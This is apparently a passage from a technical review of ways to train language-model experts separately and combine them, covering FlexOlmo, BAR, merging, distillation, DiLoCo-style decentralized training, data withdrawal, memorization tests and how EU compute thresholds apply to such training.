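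Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang (2025) released *MixtureKit*, open-source software for both methods. They point out that Branch-Train-Stitch needs enough memory to hold every expert model in full.

### Joining experts without pooling their text

BTX's joint training stage requires text from every domain in one place, so hospitals or publishers that cannot share their data cannot use it. *FlexOlmo*, from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, replaces that stage by making the expert layers compatible while they train separately.

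All the data owners start from the same public model. Each owner builds a small mixture-of-experts model with two copies of the public feedforward blocks, freezes one copy and all the attention blocks, and trains the other copy on private text. The trained copy is the owner's expert, and it learns to work alongside the frozen public copy. Since every owner trains with the same frozen parts, the experts should also work with one another, and the attention weights don't need to be averaged because they are identical.

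The router still has to choose between expert layers that have never met. FlexOlmo builds it from one vector, or row, for each expert layer:

$$W_r = \begin{bmatrix} r_{\text{pub}} \\ r_1 \\ \vdots \\ r_n \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \text{score}_i(x) = r_i \cdot x + b_i$$

Owner $i$ starts $r_i$ as the average of vectors that represent a sample of the private documents, then trains it together with the expert layer. The public row $r_{\text{pub}}$ stays frozen. Stacking the rows joins the experts. Because each private row was trained only against the public one, FlexOlmo gives the private rows a negative bias $b_i$, so a private expert layer is chosen over the public one only if its score is higher by a margin. An optional last step tunes the rows on public text that resembles the private sets.

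The first test used a 7-billion-parameter public model and private sets of maths, educational text and code, with 50 billion tokens of training on each. These are the average scores on 24 tasks:

| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo without coordinated training | 38.8 |
| BTX, with joint training on public text only | 40.0 |
| BTM | 43.4 |
| Unrestricted mixture-of-experts model, same computation | 46.3 |
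| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Unrestricted mixture-of-experts model, twice the computation | 51.5 |

When each owner continued training the public model without a frozen partner, most of the benefit disappeared. The paper attributes this to the expert models drifting too far from one another and from the public model. The optional router tuning matters much less, since FlexOlmo scored 46.7 without it.

The unrestricted models were trained on the combined text. One given the same computation as FlexOlmo could process only half the text and scored lower than FlexOlmo. Another, given twice the computation, processed all the text and scored 3.7 points higher than FlexOlmo. BTX's low score is weak evidence about BTX as designed, because its joint stage had no access to the private text.

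More than four fifths of FlexOlmo's lead over BTM comes from maths, where it scored 50.7 and BTM scored 21.2. BTM's own maths expert scored 50.4 alone, but BTM's weighting of its experts failed to make use of that ability. FlexOlmo's advantage is therefore largely in choosing the right expert for a task. BTM did better on code, as in Meta's test, scoring 22.3 to FlexOlmo's 17.3. With all seven private datasets and 31 tasks, FlexOlmo scored 52.4 and BTM using its top two experts scored 47.6, but FlexOlmo ran 20 billion of its 37 billion parameters for each token.

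The expert layers may not need to be so large. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) took finished FlexOlmo expert layers and stored only a compressed version of the difference between each one and the public layer. The compressed model scored 47.2 on 120 tasks with 10.75 billion parameters, while the original scored 45.5 with 33.27 billion. They used scores on the same benchmarks to choose how much to compress each expert layer, which may explain some of the improvement. But even if the two models performed equally well, the compressed one would need much less memory.

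*EMO* (2026) doesn't need the domain labels that FlexOlmo and BTX both require. It trains a mixture-of-experts model jointly, rather than training the experts separately, and makes all the tokens in a document use the same small pool of expert layers. Groups of expert layers then come to specialize, so a user can run one group alone.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

BTX and FlexOlmo were designed for pretraining. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to later stages of training with a method called BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route). They started from a 7-billion-parameter model that was already fine-tuned for chat and added expert layers for maths, code, tool use and safety. The maths and code experts each went through mid-training (further pretraining on text from the domain), fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement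 learning with automatically checked answers. The tool use and safety experts went through only fine-tuning.

FlexOlmo's rule of freezing everything except the new expert layer failed here. The tool-use examples contain special tokens that the starting model had never learned, and the rule freezes the weights that represent tokens. Letting those weights change raised the tool-use score from 20.3, hardly above the 19.6 of a model with no tool-use training, to 46.4. In reinforcement learning on maths, the reward did not rise until the shared layers could change too. Morrison and colleagues suggest that pretraining mostly adds knowledge, which feedforward blocks can hold, while the later stages also change behaviour that depends on attention.

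BAR therefore keeps the shared layers frozen during mid-training and unfreezes them in steps afterwards. Fine-tuning can change the layers that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, and reinforcement learning can change everything except the original feedforward blocks. BAR then averages the shared weights across the domains and trains only the router, on 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples. Unlike FlexOlmo's optional step, this router training uses examples from every domain.

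Averaged over seven categories of benchmark, the results were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.3 |
| Parameter averaging, after mid-training | 6.5 |
| Parameter averaging, without mid-training | 36.9 |
| BTX | 46.7 |
| Retraining one model, without mid-training | 47.8 |
| BAR | 49.1 |
| Retraining one model, with mid-training | 50.5 |

Code accounts for nearly all of the 1.4-point gap between BAR and full retraining, and for all of BAR's lead over BTX, which did better on maths and tool use. All of the added training lowered chat scores, from 48.9 for the starting model to 38.7 for BAR and 43.2 for the fully retrained model.

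In return, BAR lets a model be upgraded with less training. When Morrison and colleagues replaced the code expert with a newer one and retrained only the router, the code score rose by 16.5 points and no other category fell by more than half a point. Full retraining would have required processing all the domains again.

However, running the model takes a lot of compute. BAR scored 48.2 with four of its five expert layers active in each block, but only 36.8 with three, and its maths score fell from 55.1 to 19.5. It therefore gets hardly any of the usual compute saving from leaving expert layers idle. The ordinary model retrained without mid-training came within 1.3 points of BAR with a single feedforward block per layer.

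### Why averaging fails after long separate training

Parameter averaging after mid-training left Morrison and colleagues with a model that barely worked. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, set out the usual explanation. Models that start from the same weights and change only a little tend to stay in one region of low loss, and the average of two such models lies in that region too. For two models with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and a loss $\mathcal{L}$,

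$$\mathcal{L}\!\left(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) - \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)}{2} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

where $\beta$ limits how sharply the loss curves. If the models move twice as far apart, the possible damage is four times as large. This is only an upper limit, so distant models can still average well if the loss happens to stay low between them. It does explain why BTM's averages need a seed phase, and why more separate training makes averaging riskier.

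In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on 10,000 maths examples and another on 10,000 code examples, then averaged the two in different proportions. As the share of the code model rose, accuracy on a maths test fell from about 85 per cent to below 50, and no proportion produced a model that matched both specialists in their own subjects. They also averaged a model trained to reason at length with one trained to answer briefly. The merged model gave long or short answers depending on which of the two had more weight, whatever the prompt asked for.

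They address this by making the models less specialized. In one test, each copy trained on 70 per cent of its own kind of example and 30 per cent of the other. The averages then did well on both maths and code over a wide range of proportions. In each round, the full method trains the copies, searches for the best average, and uses that average as the starting point for the next round, which keeps the copies from drifting far. On two base models, it had the highest average score of the methods they compared, but they tested it only with fine-tuning on examples. Each copy also needs some of the others' data, which owners of private text could not supply.

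The damage from averaging depends on how much training came before it. After Kim and colleagues' short fine-tuning, an ordinary average with carefully chosen weights still scored 83.1 on the maths test, compared with 84.4 for the maths specialist. Morrison and colleagues' models had gone through mid-training on large bodies of text, and their average scored close to zero on maths.

### Teaching one model from many

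Recent work on large models keeps the separate training but often replaces merging with distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate others, its teachers. In the version now common, the student writes its own answer to a prompt, and the specialist for that domain supplies its next-token probabilities at each position. If the student's probabilities are $p$ and the specialist's are $q$, training reduces

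$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

summed over the possible next tokens $v$. The quantity is zero when the two agree exactly. Because the student practises on its own answers, it also gets corrections for its own mistakes, which it would not get by copying the specialist's answers.

*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation with merging, using six specialists trained separately from one checkpoint of a 35-billion-parameter model. In their own domains, the specialists scored an average of 3.6 points higher than the checkpoint. Parameter averaging recovered 24 per cent of that gain. TIES, a merging method that drops small weight changes and resolves conflicts between the rest, recovered 42 per cent. The paper's distillation method recovered 97 per cent in a model of the original size. Four of the six domains were scored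 on unpublished company benchmarks, but the method also recovered 97.5 per cent in a test with open models.

This method still uses merging to initialize the student, which starts as the average of the checkpoint and all six specialists. This makes its predictions closer to theirs and easier to correct. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes the same two steps, merging and then distillation, for models that handle images and text. *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains mathematically why merging helps. If the specialists are close enough together, a suitably weighted average of their weights is approximately the best solution to the distillation problem, and training is needed to correct the remaining error.

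Developers already use this kind of distillation at scale. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling twelve specialists, each with 250 billion parameters, into one model. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling five, and gives as a reason that parameter averaging often improves performance in one domain but worsens it in another. The student needs no more computing resources to run than one specialist, unlike a BTM ensemble or BAR. But whoever trains it needs access to every specialist and to prompts from every domain, and the resulting model has no separate part that an owner could later withdraw.

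## What does it change for training spread over many sites and owners?

In 2022, Li and colleagues hoped that groups with different budgets and interests would build open language models together by adding expert models to a shared collection. BTM makes contributing easier because contributors need no connection to one another while they train. But newer methods can train one shared model over ordinary internet links, so a slow connection is no longer a strong reason to choose BTM. Its remaining advantage is that each owner can train on its own schedule, keep its text private and later withdraw its expert model.

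### How much traffic it saves

Li and colleagues trained their 1.3-billion-parameter models for 12,000 updates using 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each, so a full set of weights or gradients is 2.6 GB. If eight sites each held a copy of the model, each would have to send about 2.6 GB and receive about 2.6 GB to average their gradients, a total of 5.2 GB per site. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) also puts the traffic at roughly twice the size of the gradients.

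The table compares an exchange at every step with one every 500 steps, the interval that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) chose in *DiLoCo*. With BTM, a site only downloads the seed model and uploads the finished expert model. The times assume transfers in one direction at a time at 60 megabits per second, a typical upload speed for a home connection according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

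| Method | Exchanges | Traffic per site | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronized training | 12,000 | 62 TB | 96 days |
| Exchange every 500 steps | 24 | 125 GB | 4.6 hours |
| BTM | One download, one upload | 5.2 GB | 12 minutes |

This rough estimate ignores compression and any overlap between transfer and training. It also counts all 12,000 updates, although BTM spends half of them training the seed model at one site. Counting only the other half would halve the figures in the first two rows.

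Li and colleagues set the number of updates so that training took about 48 hours, or 14 seconds per update. Over a home connection, synchronized training would need 12 minutes of transfer after each 14-second update, which is impractical. Exchanging every 500 updates adds only about 10 per cent to the 48 hours, and BTM saves most of that by skipping these exchanges. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from exchanging rarely.

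A company that owns all the sites has even less need for BTM, because it can connect them with fast fibre. Developers have already trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, as Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI outlines a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

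BTM makes scheduling easier because expert models can train at different times on small groups of GPUs. On Li and colleagues' shared cluster, these smaller jobs started sooner and were interrupted less often than the single large job.

### Training one shared model instead

DiLoCo also gives each site its own copy of the model and its own share of the text. After 500 steps, the sites compare their copies with the model they all started from. If $\theta^{(t-1)}$ is that starting model and $\theta_i^{(t)}$ is the copy at site $i$, the average change over $k$ sites is

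$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_i^{(t)}\right).$$

A second optimizer uses $\Delta^{(t)}$ to update the shared model, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds. Every site then restarts training from the updated model. With only one round and no momentum, this would be the same as averaging BTM's expert models with uniform weights, which did worse than an ordinary model in Li and colleagues' tests. Douillard and colleagues also call a single exchange at the end suboptimal.

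Regular exchanges keep the copies similar enough to average. In tests on models with 150 million parameters, exchanging every 1,000 steps gave a perplexity only 2.9 per cent higher than exchanging every 50. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that longer intervals harm the model more because the copies drift apart, which makes the average of their changes a less useful update.

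With eight sites, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for synchronized training with the same computation and number of steps. Douillard and colleagues had sorted the text by clustering, much as in c-BTM, so that each site had a different kind. Dividing the text at random gave about the same final result. Sites with specialized text can therefore still train one general model together.

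The efficiency loss at larger scales is less certain. Epoch AI infers from a 2025 scaling study that spreading training over eight sites instead of one is like losing a third of the training computation. Kryś and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that DiLoCo can beat ordinary training in some settings and improves with model size.

Several groups have used related methods for large public training runs. The last column below gives a rough estimate of training compute, using the common rule of six operations per parameter per token.

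| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these runs. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs could join. Participants exchanged updates every 30 steps, compressed more than 146-fold. The model trained on about half as much text as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, and beat it on two of seven benchmarks and trailed it on five. That is a good result for training over the internet, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes a system that can pretrain an even larger model, with 107 billion parameters, over a 1-gigabit-per-second link.

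For Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues instead lowered the hardware requirement by splitting the model into seven consecutive stages, so that each participant held only one. Over 40 days, 330 contributors took part, mostly with consumer GPUs. The run processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a data centre would have with the same available computing power.

Open runs like these have to guard against bad contributions, because every accepted update changes the model for everyone. Covenant-72B used a validator that measured whether a contribution lowered the loss on small samples of text. BTM makes this simpler. The group can test a finished expert model before accepting it, though testing can miss a hidden flaw, and can drop the expert later without retraining the others.

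### What contributors still need

Somebody has to train the seed model first. For *FlexOlmo*, this took 512 H100 GPUs three days and 1 trillion tokens, while each data owner later trained on 50 billion tokens, so most of the work happened on one cluster before any owner began. Each owner's site also needs fast links between its GPUs, because training a single expert model is still synchronized. Methods with a joint training stage afterwards, such as BTX, return the training to one place.

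A community can avoid training a seed model by starting from a released one, as the c-BTM and x-ELM experiments did. It could also train the seed over the internet. Douillard and colleagues found that starting DiLoCo from random weights, rather than from a model already trained in one place, raised perplexity by only about 0.1.

A bigger limitation is that each expert model in BTM must fit on its contributor's hardware, and training takes several times as much memory as the weights alone. A hundred contributors with small machines can train a hundred small specialists but not one model a hundred times larger. Joining the specialists into a mixture-of-experts model adds expert layers but keeps the seed model's depth and width. Splitting one model across machines, as in Pluralis-8B, avoids this limit but requires the machines to communicate constantly.

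Contributors also have unequal hardware. Ersoy, Kolehmainen and Andrade (2025), at the company Gensyn, tested BTM with unequal expert models in *HDEE*. In one version, harder domains got larger models. In another, all models were the same size, but those for harder domains trained longer. The total computation was about the same as with equal models.

At least one unequal version had or tied for the best perplexity in 20 of 21 domains. But seven of those 20 were exact ties between all three versions, and longer training accounted for most of the gains. With the largest models, between 90 and 135 million parameters, unequal sizes did better than equal ones in four domains, worse in eight and the same in nine. These results only weakly support mixing sizes, but they do show that the ensemble still works when the sizes differ. Models of different sizes cannot be averaged, and each size needs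 its own seed model.

### Taking data out again

BTM's clearest advantage for data owners is that they can withdraw an expert model. Li and colleagues tested this with models of 125 million parameters by removing the expert model for each training domain in turn. Perplexity on the removed domain rose by an average of 9.4 points, from 17.2, when the seed model had trained on all eight domains, and by 13.6 points, from 19.2, when it had trained only on JavaScript code. The first rise was smaller, as expected, because the seed model retained some information about the removed text.

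A community that uses a released model as its seed often cannot check whether that model was trained on a given text, because many developers do not publish their training data. The text may also appear in another domain's data, for example when a web crawl contains copies of news articles.

The 64-domain run would not have allowed clean removal. Its seed had trained on the first eight domains, and the other 56 expert models started from averages of earlier ones. Clean removal would require every expert model to branch directly from a seed trained on none of the restricted text, which would lose the benefit of building on earlier expert models.

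FlexOlmo follows this stricter rule. All its expert layers start from the public model, and its developers used a classifier to keep news out of the public text. When they removed the news expert layers, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks. BTX and BAR don't allow such clean removal because both average the experts' attention weights into parts shared by the whole model.

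### Recovering private text from the weights

A model can memorize its training text, so documents may not stay private even if they never leave their owner's site. FlexOlmo's developers tested this with 10,000 documents from the maths set. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of each document and had it continue the text ten times. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least a 90 per cent match for the original.

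They extracted 1.6 per cent of the documents from a complete maths expert model and 0.7 per cent from FlexOlmo with its maths expert layers. A model that had never seen the maths set still produced 0.1 per cent, probably because some openings have only one likely continuation. The paper treats these rates as a likely upper limit for its datasets, because the maths set was the smallest and the training went through it three times. A more determined attacker might still extract more.

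The higher figure is more relevant to BTM because its contributors hand over complete expert models. A leak of 1.6 per cent might be tolerable for published textbooks but would not be for medical records. FlexOlmo's developers recommend that owners of sensitive text use differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much any one document can affect the weights.

With ensembling, an owner could also keep its expert model on its own machines and send only its predictions. These would take about 100 kB per token of text with the 50,264-token vocabulary that Li and colleagues used. But users would have to send their text to every owner, and no token could be produced until the slowest reply arrived.

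### Rules based on large clusters

Many proposals for overseeing advanced AI assume that training it requires a large, visible cluster. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that limits on training computation work only if dangerous models need such clusters and models below the limit are safe. Low-communication training weakens the first condition, because a developer could spread a run over many small sites. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, by analogy with splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a calculation that training BLOOM, a large open model, could be split into 58 pieces of 10²² operations each.

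Proposed responses include watching for unusual data transfers and limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. Kryś and colleagues doubt that monitoring traffic would be easy, because INTELLECT-1's sites exchanged updates only every 38 minutes and could have waited longer. They also worry that nobody could shut down a fully decentralised run. They still expect large companies to lead, because these companies can use the same methods and have far more chips.

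Epoch AI's figures support that expectation. At the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models. Computation for the internet runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leading developers, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that they will catch up before 2030, because volunteers would have to supply an enormous number of chips.

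These arguments are about low-communication training in general, and they apply differently to BTM. BTM's traffic would be harder to notice, because one download and one upload look like ordinary use of an open model. BTM would also be harder to shut down, because every contributor has a complete working model. But it is a poor way to hide the training of a very large model. Splitting BLOOM's computation into 58 BTM runs would produce 58 smaller specialists instead of one BLOOM, and a memory limit on each site would cap the size of each specialist.

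### How the EU counts computation

Under the European Union's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. By the estimates above, even Covenant-72B used only about a twentieth of that. With BTM, however, it is unclear which computation to add together. Suppose a seed model takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations and ten owners each use another 10²⁴ to train an expert model. Each expert model, including its seed, has used 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, but the whole collection has used 1.6 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

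The word "cumulative" suggests adding up the computation used to train each part once somebody joins the parts into one network. The Commission's guidelines treat smaller versions of a model similarly. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the total for a distilled or compressed version includes the computation used for the original model. It is less clear whether the total should be added up for separate expert models that a user only runs side by side. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act.

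Responsibility is also hard to assign. According to HackerNoon's *EU doubles down on AI red tape*, a rough guide is that someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one after using more than a third of the original's training computation. In Li and colleagues' largest eight-domain run, each expert used an eighth as much computation as the seed model. If eight different owners had each trained one expert, none would have passed the one-third threshold, although together they would have used as much computation as the seed.
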